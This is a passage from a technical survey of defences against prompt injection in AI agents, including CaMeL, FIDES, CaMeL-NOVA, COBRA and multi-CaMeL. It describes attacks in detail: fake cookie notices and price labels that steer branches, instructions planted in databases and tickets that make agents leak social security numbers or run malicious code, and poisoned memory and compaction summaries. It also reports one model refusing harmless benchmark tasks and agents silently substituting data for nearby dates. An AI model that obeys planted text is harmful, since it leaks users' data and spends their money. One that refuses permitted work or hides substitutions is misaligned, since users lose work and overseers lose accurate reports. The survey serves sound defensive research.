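If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets tmp to False and the interpreter marks tmp as secret. The program then skips the line that would change rich, so the interpreter never marks rich as secret, and the policy allows the email. If the balance is below the threshold, rich becomes False and the program sends no email. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is above the threshold by whether the email arrives. This leak occurs because CaMeL marks a variable only when the program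 changes it, even though leaving rich unchanged also reveals something about the balance.

Another flaw is in the code around the interpreter. When a plan fails, CaMeL asks the privileged model for a new one, and this retry loop does not track secrets. An attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether a policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. The privileged model may also see error messages that depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages but gives no formal guarantee that this is enough. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text written in the plan made CaMeL treat the value as trusted.

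The first two flaws require an unusual program, which an attacker can't directly plant in an email because the privileged model writes the plan before any model reads the email. The flaw with inserted text is more worrying because an ordinary plan might insert text when it composes a message. All three are faults in the boundary itself, and more rules about what each tool may do would not fix them.

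To rule out such faults, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that its interpreter satisfies *noninterference*. This means that changing only the secret inputs does not change what an outsider can observe, and changing only the untrusted inputs does not change any result labelled as trusted.

The exact statement has to allow for chance, because language models give varying answers, and for runs that never finish or that a policy stops. Take two sets of inputs that look the same to an observer. Let μ₀ and μ₁ give the probability of each outcome the observer might see. Each adds up to less than 1 if some runs produce no result. The theorem says that there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that

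μ₀ ≤ ω and μ₁ ≤ ω for every outcome.

If every run finishes, μ₀ and μ₁ must therefore be identical. The statistical distance between them is half the sum of their absolute differences over all outcomes. If a fraction d₀ of the first runs and d₁ of the second produce no result, this distance is at most (d₀ + d₁)/2. For example, if 2 per cent of the first runs and 4 per cent of the second don't finish, the distance is at most 0.03, and the probability of any observable event differs by at most 4 percentage points.

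LLMbda enforces this partly by stopping a run when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change the public record of the conversation. It also handles retries differently, by having the agent test its plan on artificial data and touch the real account only once the plan works. The proofs are machine-checked and cover the same interpreter that calls the language model.

Real tasks sometimes need an exception, so a plan may *endorse* an untrusted value, or relabel it as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but it does weaken the protection against untrusted data. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed them.

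With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its policies on. Endorsement explains part of this difference, and the agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. The theorems treat every tool and data source as part of the program, so they don't show that a real bank's software behaves as modelled or that a developer labelled its data correctly.

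### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL normally discovers that a plan breaks a policy only when it reaches the forbidden call, after it has paid for all the earlier steps and perhaps changed something. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to examine the whole plan first:

1. It converts the program into a diagram of states, one for each point the program can reach, with every branch included. A loop becomes a free choice between another round and leaving.
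2. It marks each state with the tool called there and whether the arguments come from trusted sources.
3. A program called a model checker searches every path for a violation of the rules.
4. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the offending path to the privileged model and asks for a corrected plan.

One of the rules is AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted). AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids any direct message to a recipient whose address comes from an untrusted source. If the same rule applied to email, the plan for Bob's document would violate it even if the notes contained no attack, because the address comes from the quarantined model.

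CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies in the comparison. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeL still checks every call. Both systems ran on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks present. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted. They agreed on 59 of the remaining 75.

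CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of calls, which CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express because each policy checks one call. For example, a security team might require its agent to confirm which computer is infected before disconnecting it. In a test with seven rules, most of them about order, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows a difference in scope and is little evidence of how often real plans break such rules.

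### Microsoft's FIDES

A program fixed in advance suits tasks whose steps the user can foresee. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which instead lets the privileged model plan one step at a time. After each tool call, FIDES shows the model the trusted parts of the result and replaces the untrusted parts with variable names. The model can pass these variables to tools or have a quarantined model process them.

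FIDES also lets the privileged model read a variable's contents, which CaMeL's design avoids. After that, FIDES treats the model's decisions as untrusted, and its policies block consequential actions such as a bank transfer. FIDES also allows a milder option, in which the quarantined model can answer only yes or no. A policy may accept that answer because it gives an attacker just one bit of influence. The FIDES tests did not include this option.

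A text made from two documents takes its labels from both. Only people allowed to read both documents may read the text, so if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read the result. The trust label includes everyone who could have written either document, because any of them may have influenced the text.

FIDES's guarantee for secrets is weaker than noninterference. It stops a secret from passing directly into a public message, but not from influencing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues argue that also preventing this influence would amount to banning every publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. LLMbda's banking results suggest that the agent need not be restricted that much, at least for one kind of task.

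Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent without policy checks, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They counted 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off and none with them on. With the checks on, FIDES's utility ranged from 41 per cent for travel tasks to 59 per cent for office tasks. Using the stronger model o1 raised the travel figure to 68 per cent.

The zero depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The result therefore shows that FIDES enforces correct labels, but a developer doesn't know which attacks will come and would have to decide which fields a stranger could write to.

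## Computer-use agents: attacks that choose among approved actions

CaMeL can plan in advance because each of its tools always does the same thing, as send_email always sends an email. A *computer-use agent* reads screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can use any program a person can. But a click at a given point may open a preview or confirm a payment, depending on which button is there. Such an agent usually takes a new screenshot after every action and has one model choose the next step, which exposes that model to any text a stranger gets onto the screen.

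In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL, whose planning model never reads untrusted data, to this setting.

### Planning for an unseen screen

In their design, CaMeL-NOVA, the privileged model writes the whole program before the agent looks at anything. It cannot know whether a browser is open or whether a website will show a cookie notice, so the program needs a branch for each possibility. Each step has three parts:

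1. *Observe.* The program asks a quarantined model that can read images to describe the screen.
2. *Verify.* Another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and reports whether they match.
3. *Act.* The interpreter takes the branch for that answer. If the branch includes a click, the quarantined model supplies the coordinates.

CaMeL-NOVA's plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the steps in CaMeL-NOVA's plans are fallbacks that go unused in a given run. Only 9 per cent of the branches depend solely on values inside the plan, such as loop counters, and the rest depend on what happens on the screen. In the AgentDojo plans, 79 per cent of branches depend only on values inside the plan.

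Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies, because a policy cannot tell from coordinates alone whether a click is harmful.

They report that the design retains up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved alone in one attempt. With Claude as the quarantined model, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. UI-TARS, a small open model, lost less. It solved 60 of 339 tasks alone, while within CaMeL-NOVA it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. The reported 19 per cent improvement for small models compares three attempts with one.

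Other groups measured much lower utility. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 400 web tasks with three leading models. CaMeL-NOVA completed 13.17 per cent of them, compared with 55.12 per cent for an ordinary agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports that CaMeL-NOVA completed 8.3 per cent of 36 OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an ordinary agent. Both groups were promoting rival designs, and their setups differed from the original.

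Much of the loss seems to come from planning without seeing the page. Secure-CUA shows its planner each page with strangers' content masked, and the planner writes a short program for the next action only. Secure-CUA completed 53.55 per cent of the 400 tasks, almost as many as the ordinary agent.

### The fake cookie notice

Foerster and colleagues also found that their own design is vulnerable to an attack they call *branch steering*. The attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the quarantined model gives a false answer, and the program then follows a path that suits the attacker.

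Plans for web tasks usually include a routine that finds a cookie notice and clicks its button. An attacker can buy a banner ad and make it look like a cookie notice. When the program queries the quarantined model for the button's position, it gets the position of the fake button, and the click opens the attacker's website. The attack succeeded every time the plan's cookie routine closely resembled the one the attacker expected.

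The researchers tried two defences. One used a second model to compare each answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other added a third model to check the screenshot. The first flagged 6 of 10 attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The second, tested against a different version of the attack, flagged 5 of 10 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 17 harmless tasks. Neither defence caught a further attack, in which the researchers adjusted a banner's pixels until UI-TARS clicked the wrong link on a drug-information site and gave a plausible reason for doing so.

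An attacker's options still depend on the plan. Opening a malicious website takes one false answer. Diverting a bank transfer requires a plan that already makes a transfer and at least two false answers that fit together, such as false positions for the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and sends something.

An attacker can also do harm without changing which branch the program takes. Choudhary and colleagues asked CaMeL-NOVA to upvote a post on a forum. In four out of five runs, planted content made the quarantined model return the position of another post's downvote button, so the program ran as written but clicked that button instead.

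### STEER-Bench

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark for measuring how often such attacks work. It has 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and clinical doses. Some tasks have several versions, for a total of 199 attack cases. The researchers ran 74 of these on both an ordinary agent and CaMeL-NOVA. The others need abilities that those agents lack, such as calling outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for agents.

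Attacks succeeded in 67 of the 74 cases (90.5 per cent) against the ordinary agent and in 65 (87.8 per cent) against CaMeL-NOVA.

 

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a certain lamp if it costs at most $50, and otherwise to add it to a wish list:

```
price = read_screen("What does the lamp cost?", Number)
if price <= 50:
    click(find("Buy now"))
else:
    click(find("Add to wish list"))
```

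The lamp costs $80, but an attacker has posted a review with a picture that looks like the shop's price label and reads "$40". The quarantined model reports 40, the interpreter takes the first branch, and the user pays $80.

The plan contained every action the agent took, so control-flow integrity held. The attack still violated data-flow integrity, because the user had authorised a purchase only at $50 or less. As in Bernstein's example of qmail's outgoing mail program, the attack did harm without crossing a privilege boundary.

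The split does stop attacks that need a new action. On another benchmark, OS-Harm, CaMeL-NOVA blocked all 51 attacks that Zingrillo and colleagues tried. STEER-Bench concentrates on attacks that a fixed plan does not cover, so its success rates do not predict how often real attacks would work. In nine of its cases, however, the attacker tried to add an action outside the plan, and 89 per cent of these attempts succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA. This is puzzling, but the benchmark scores outcomes, so these attacks may have reached their goals through steps the plan already allowed.

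Seip and colleagues, by contrast, recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL-NOVA, even when the planted text merely replaced one value with another. But in up to 81 per cent of those runs, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Many of the attacks may therefore have failed only because the agent was failing at tasks in general.

Both agents in the STEER-Bench comparison read the screen with UI-TARS, and a stronger model might be harder to fool. Claude Opus 5, with its default safeguards, resisted all ten hard attacks that Seip and colleagues tried on it. But that protection depends on the model's judgement, and the split was supposed to remove the need to rely on it.

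Other designs have the same gap. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replace clicks with named website operations. Their agent completed 77.8 per cent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded on WASP, a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages. But they explicitly exclude attacks that select among permitted branches. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a false answer of the right type can make their agent act on the wrong item.

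*Trident* (2026), a design for agents that call tools, instead limits the number of choices. With a total budget of three bits, an attacker can select among at most eight sequences of actions. But the lamp example needs only one bit, the answer to whether the price is at most $50.

### COBRA: limits for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues propose a defence called COBRA, which accepts that an attacker may influence the choice of branch and restricts what each branch can do. It checks web requests instead of clicks, using a modified version of the proxy from *ceLLMate* (2025). A proxy is a program that the agent's web traffic must pass through. For the lamp, COBRA would work as follows:

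1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and an approved description of the shop's website. This description, an *agent sitemap*, lists the site's operations and the fields in each request.
2. Ordinary code identifies the branches, and the privileged model attaches limits to each. The first branch may only order this lamp from this shop, with a price field of at most 50. The second may only add the lamp to the wish list.
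3. The agent opens the site. The fake label still sends it down the first branch, and it clicks "Buy now".
4. The browser prepares an order carrying the real price, $80. The proxy compares this with the branch's limits and blocks the order.

The order itself contains the true price, so COBRA doesn't have to detect the fake label. Similar checks apply to MCP tool calls. Limits from an outer branch still hold inside a nested one, and permissions end when the agent leaves the branch they belong to.

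None of the 199 attacks succeeded against the complete system. When the researchers reran each attack with one protection switched off, 174 (87.4 per cent) succeeded.

| Protection switched off | Cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on field values | 26 | 100% |
| Limits on destinations | 24 | 100% |
| Checks on MCP calls | 15 | 67% |
| Same limits for web requests and MCP | 72 | 100% |
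| Trusted sources for important values | 33 | 55% |
| Detection of changed descriptions | 5 | 80% |
| Separation of planning from reading | 9 | 67% |
| Expiry of permissions between branches | 10 | 100% |
| Limits in nested branches | 5 | 80% |

Where the rate stayed below 100 per cent, another check or the model's own refusal blocked some attacks. The ablations therefore show that each protection matters in at least some cases, though several rows are based on very few cases.

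COBRA retained 97 per cent of utility on STEER-Bench's harmless runs, but the baseline was CaMeL-NOVA, which already lacked an ordinary agent's freedom to replan. COBRA was also compared with ordinary agents on 361 OSWorld-MCP tasks, with up to five attempts each. With Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, COBRA completed 38.8 per cent of the tasks, while the same model as an ordinary agent completed 51.0 per cent. With GPT-5 planning and UI-TARS reading the screen, COBRA completed 36.8 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an ordinary UI-TARS agent.

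The zero also depends on the privileged model writing the right limits. The researchers wrote the correct limits for 30 cases by hand and compared them with COBRA's. COBRA's limits gave the right decision on every test in 28 cases. They blocked a legitimate operation in one of the remaining cases and allowed an unauthorised operation in the other.

### Where the checks stop

COBRA does not verify that a branch condition is true. If the lamp costs $40 but the fake label shows $80, the agent adds it to the wish list, and the proxy allows it. If the shop's order request contains only an item number, the proxy cannot check the price, and even the original attack succeeds. COBRA also does not count operations, so an agent could repeat a permitted payment.

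The privileged model can avoid relying on untrusted text by asking the user for a missing value before the agent starts. It asked in 20 of 22 cases where the request left out something important. In a follow-up with 11 harmless tasks, the agent completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the value. When the simulated user told it to use the record on file, it stopped safely every time without completing the task.

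The proxies inspect only web requests and MCP calls. An email program may send messages through a different protocol, and a desktop program may write straight to the disk. Of the 51 OS-Harm attacks, 30 used channels the web proxy does not inspect, and only the fixed plan stopped them. A malicious tool server can also do something harmful in response to an ordinary call, which COBRA cannot distinguish from a legitimate one. In MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools, 13 of the 1,223 cases were of this kind, and COBRA blocked the other 1,210.

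Without an approved sitemap, COBRA can restrict only which websites the agent contacts. In one WASP case, the user wants to comment on an issue on GitLab, a code-sharing site, but injected text makes the agent add a deploy key, which gives its holder access to the code. Both requests go to GitLab, so COBRA allows both. Of 19 such request-level attacks, 14 succeeded without sitemaps and none with them. Two further attacks changed only the wording of an authorised message, which COBRA could not check with or without sitemaps.

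Few websites publish these sitemaps. The researchers built a tool that drafts them by crawling a site, and the drafts covered every necessary operation for 18 of 25 web tasks. Someone still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes.

Seip and colleagues check whether the values themselves are true. Before their agent acts on a value it read in untrusted content, ordinary code compares that value with an expectation derived from a trusted source, such as the user's contact book. An attacker can make this check fail but cannot choose a value that passes. No attack succeeded in their 78 value-substitution tasks, while 38.5 to 43.6 per cent succeeded against an undefended agent. But the check needs an independent source, and some facts have none. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's description may be the only place to check it.

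## Agents that call other agents: untrusted data passed on as instructions

The agents described so far work alone, but many products divide a job among several. A central agent, the *orchestrator*, delegates parts of the user's request to specialised agents, such as one that queries a database and one that sends messages. This resembles privilege separation, because neither specialised agent has the other's access. But agents usually send each other requests in ordinary language, and the receiving agent treats the sender as its user. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, gives each message the role "user" or "agent", and the client that makes a request may itself be an agent. An attacker who gets text into such a request can therefore give instructions with the user's authority.

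### Hijacking through delegation

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked systems built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the simplest attack, the user asks to see a file that contains malicious code and a fake error message saying the file must be run as a program before anyone can view it. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator tells the code-running agent to run the file.

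A web version of this attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of attempts, depending on the framework and its settings, while ordinary prompt injections succeeded in at most 1 per cent. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Still, GPT-4o ran the malicious code in 58 to 90 per cent of the web attacks, though it never did so when the user asked for it outright. In the attacks, the request reached the code-running agent looking like a routine step in the user's task. Triedman and colleagues identify this as a case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which one agent makes the attacker's request look legitimate to the next.

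Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) reproduces the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit. In one variation, a model screens web pages for malicious instructions, but the attacker puts the instruction in the web address, which the model doesn't screen.

Access controls on the data do not solve the problem either. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (*OMNI-LEAK*, 2026) built a system whose database agent could read employees' social security numbers only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker planted an instruction in a public table. When a privileged user asked a harmless question that made the agent read that table, the agent also fetched the private numbers and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

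Four of the five models tested were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once every 4 to 9 queries, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. But when Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini powered the other agents, the system leaked them about once every 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, removing the wording that would have led Sonnet 4 to treat it as suspicious.

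The security company AppOmni found the same weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist. Its researcher created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's, and put an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a restricted ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket. The attack relied on default settings that let agents discover and recruit each other (The Hacker News, 2025), and it worked with the product's protection against prompt injection turned on. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a tool for monitoring these agents, but its main advice, which can be followed without the tool, is to put agents in separate teams and require human approval for powerful actions.

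*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on multi-agent systems and describes the recurring fault in delegation as a loss of "origin, purpose, or scope" along the chain of agents.

### Three protected agents and a successful attack

None of these systems kept its planning models away from untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether keeping such data away from the planning model in every agent would make the whole system safe. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send email and Slack messages. Each was a CaMeL agent with its own privileged model, quarantined model and interpreter. The researchers left CaMeL's data policies off to test control-flow integrity alone.

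The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The orchestrator's plan, slightly simplified, was:

```
info    = database_agent("Retrieve the job applicant information.")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this", info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

An attacker had planted text in the database asking for the applicants' details to go to an outside email address. The attack then ran as follows:

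1. The database agent ran its query and returned the result, including the planted text. Its privileged model never saw the result.
2. The orchestrator stored the result in a variable, and its quarantined model summarised it. The orchestrator's privileged model never saw it either.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter inserted the summary into the request on the last line and called the notification agent.
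4. The notification agent's privileged model read the entire request as its user's instruction. It wrote a plan with two actions, a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

The first two agents followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack. The third also followed its plan, but it had based that plan on text it wrongly treated as trusted. The system as a whole lost control-flow integrity even though each agent kept its own. The attack crossed at the interface, which here is the request from one agent to another.

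Peters-Gill and colleagues call the failure *boundary laundering*. It is also a confused deputy problem. The notification agent had legitimate authority to send email and used it for an attacker, because it could not tell which words in the request came from the user. Java's Class.forName failed similarly when it trusted its immediate caller without checking who had started the chain of calls.

Protecting each agent separately stops some attacks. The OMNI-LEAK attack works only if planted text makes the database agent add a query for private data, and a CaMeL agent cannot add a step to its plan after reading the text. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the attack on CaMeL agents, it failed in all five trials. CaMeL's restriction on adding steps is stronger evidence than these trials, which are weak evidence because four of the five models in the original study leaked no more than once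 in nine queries even without protection.

### Why control-flow integrity does not compose

A security property *composes* if any system built from parts that have the property must also have it. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that control-flow integrity does not compose for agents arranged in a tree. In this arrangement, the person talks only to the top agent. Every other agent has one parent, which calls it like a tool and acts as its user.

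Their claim is that a tree of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data, even if every agent has this integrity on its own. The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two calls an agent can make, some request makes it use the result of the first in the second. The two calls may be to the same tool, and calling another agent counts as using a tool.

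If an agent has a tool that reads untrusted data and also has a child agent, some request will make it read the data and then send the child an instruction that depends on what it read. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.

If the agent has no child, it must have a parent. Some request will make the parent call the agent, receive untrusted data and call the agent again with an instruction based on that data. For example, an orchestrator might ask a database agent for a customer's latest complaint, then ask it to look up whatever the complaint mentions. The second call passes the customer's words to the agent's privileged model.

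The proof shows that an unsafe request exists, but not that users will make it or that the model will obey the planted text. Developers can also avoid the conclusion by limiting the orchestrator to a fixed set of requests that include nothing from a tool's output, which breaks the second assumption. But this makes the agents less flexible, and a general-purpose assistant is useful largely because it can base one request on the answer to another.

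### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, *multi-CaMeL*, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries an instruction for the receiving agent's privileged model. The other carries named values that this model cannot see. The last line of the orchestrator's plan becomes:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the text in 'summary' to Julie via Slack.",
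    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's privileged model reads only the message. When its plan runs, it fetches the summary by name and passes the text to Slack. The planted instruction may still reach Julie in the summary, but it cannot add an email to the plan.

As David C points out, a language model still cannot separate instructions from data, so multi-CaMeL keeps the data out of the privileged model's context.

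The orchestrator's privileged model has instructions to use the second channel for anything a tool returns, but security does not depend on its compliance. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- *The message must not depend on any tool's output.* This keeps untrusted text out of the receiving agent's instructions and is enough to restore control-flow integrity.
- *Values keep their records when they move between agents.* The notification agent still knows where the summary came from and who may read it, so a data policy can apply across the whole system.

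Under the first rule, the user's request determines the top agent's plan, including every instruction the agent can send. Those instructions determine the plans of the agents below, and so on down the tree. Together, the plans are in effect one large plan made from trusted input. Untrusted data can still affect which branches of it are taken, so branch steering remains possible.

The repair makes CaMeL's record-keeping more important. A single CaMeL agent keeps its control-flow integrity even if the interpreter's records are wrong, because its privileged model plans before any data arrives. In multi-CaMeL, a wrong record could let untrusted text into a message and let an attacker influence the next agent's plan.

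Garby and colleagues had already found such errors in CaMeL's interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits one of them, the failure to mark a variable that a program leaves unchanged because of a secret or untrusted condition. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed plans, so it avoids the leak through repeated attempts. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not discuss the flaw that made CaMeL treat an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into text. That flaw would matter most here, because the original attack depended on inserting a summary into a request.

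Anthropic takes a less strict approach in its programming agent, Claude Code. Classifiers, models that judge whether something looks dangerous, check the handoffs between an agent and its subagents. They can block a task when the agent delegates it, but only issue a warning when the result comes back. This approach leaves the agents free to base new instructions on what they read, but it depends on the classifier recognising an attack, whereas Multi-CaMeL's interpreter relies only on where the text came from.

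### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues turned the AgentDojo benchmark into *MultiAgentDojo*. They divided the tools in each of its four settings among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. In the office setting, for example, separate agents handle email, the calendar and files. Without attacks or defences, the five models they tested completed 71.7 per cent of the tasks on average, compared with 71.0 per cent on the original benchmark, so dividing the tools did not make the tasks noticeably harder.

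Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each configuration. The table shows the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

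Separate protection therefore stopped nearly every attack. The 0.2 per cent that succeeded works out to nine of 4,745 attempts, and all nine were cases of boundary laundering. In one, the user wanted to send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. The orchestrator pasted the text of each site into a request to the Slack agent, which followed an instruction hidden in that text and sent a malicious link to someone else.

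These figures are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed, because the attacks came from the original benchmark and nobody adapted them to get past CaMeL or to keep working when passed from one agent to another. The benchmark also cannot show any benefit for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because large tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every leading model evaluated. For any single model, the difference between separate protection and multi-CaMeL is too small to be statistically clear. The best reason to prefer multi-CaMeL is that it closes a known route of attack, which an attacker could learn to use more often.

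### What the repair costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured utility mainly on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 of its 141 tasks as impossible, usually because the necessary data did not exist. The models completed the following shares of the other 112:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
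|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the loss comes from putting CaMeL in each agent, which accounts for an average of 21.6 percentage points. The repair adds another 3.2 on average, but GPT-4.1 lost a further 16 points from it. The two strongest models lost less than average overall, though the amounts differed widely, at 13.4 points for Fable 5 and 0.85 for GPT-5.5.

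The repair lowered task completion more on MultiAgentDojo, where its additional loss averaged 8.7 points across the five models. GPT-5.5 completed 86.6 per cent of tasks without CaMeL, 73.2 per cent with separate protection and 66.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1 per cent without CaMeL and 84.4 per cent with either form of protection.

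Most failures occurred because the agents, like a single CaMeL agent, had to plan before seeing any data. Delegation adds a further problem because a specialised agent that cannot find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returns data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the orchestrator continues without detecting the substitution.

A system can complete a task and still produce a poor result. Peters-Gill and colleagues present one multi-CaMeL run of the website task as a success, but the orchestrator's privileged model could not read the sites, so it wrote the feedback in advance. It told Dora that it was "very impressed with the clean design" and praised Eve's posts as engaging. The hidden instruction had no effect, but the system used nothing from either website except Dora's email address.

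### Shared agents and memory

The guarantee covers only trees of agents that keep no memory between tasks. If several agents can call the same agent, and it remembers earlier conversations, untrusted text from one caller's task could affect its plan for another's. Agents may also communicate as equals, or through a shared memory or message queue, so that it is unclear when one calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these arrangements to future work, but propose as a general principle that information should not become more trusted just because it has moved to another agent.

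Trail of Bits shows how memory can break this principle. In one demonstration, a web page makes an agent save a false user preference to send any code found on a website straight to the code-running agent. When the user later visits a different page that contains code, the agent follows the saved preference.

Even a single agent can pass untrusted text to itself in this way. When a coding agent runs short of context space, it replaces its history with a summary and works from that. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested what happens when text from a tool's output ends up in the summary as if the user had written it. The planted text told the agent not to touch a certain folder, but the task required editing a file there. A fresh agent given the summary avoided the file in 92 per cent of 48 runs, compared with 98 per cent when the user had set the restriction and 6 per cent when nobody had.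 An attacker could use such a restriction to keep a reviewing agent away from a file that contains a backdoor.

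## Looser splits: typed values, short hints and shipped products

A software-repair agent usually learns what is broken from a bug report, which anyone can file. *Twin Agent* tested a split agent whose privileged model received no information from the report. It used 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in open-source projects, and planted instructions in the reports. An ordinary agent fixed 61.2 per cent of the bugs but obeyed the planted instructions 97 per cent of the time. The strictly split agent never obeyed them, but it fixed no bugs.

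Several designs therefore let some untrusted information reach the privileged model but restrict its form. Google, Anthropic and GitHub have also released agents with some kind of privilege split, each looser than CaMeL's.

### Numbers, true or false, and fixed choices

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the quarantined model's output to whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. Willison's pattern already allowed fixed choices as an exception. Jacob and colleagues combine many such values into one structured answer, which can give the privileged model a good deal of information about a document without exposing it to the text.

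These values cannot carry an attacker's instructions, because the attacker cannot put their own words into a number or a choice from a fixed set written by the developer. A long list of numbers could encode a sentence, so the design also limits the length of lists.

Their bug-fixing agent works as follows:

1. The quarantined model reads the bug report and explores a copy of the code. It returns a category for the bug, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places, each with a file number, line numbers and a role such as "suspected source".
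2. Ordinary software converts each file number into a file name, using an index made before the run.
3. A planning model, which sees these values and a clean copy of the code, writes three possible repair plans in plain English.
4. A quarantined judge, which has access to the bug report, picks the best plan and returns only its number.
5. The privileged model carries out that plan on another clean copy.

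The plans may contain free text because the model that wrote them never saw the report.

This agent fixed 45.0 per cent of 180 bugs, compared with 68.3 per cent for an ordinary agent. Line numbers and categories leave out much of what a bug report explains. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger gap, with 14.6 per cent for this agent and 49.7 per cent for the ordinary one. The ordinary agent also improved between the two versions, so a better split cannot explain all of this agent's improvement.

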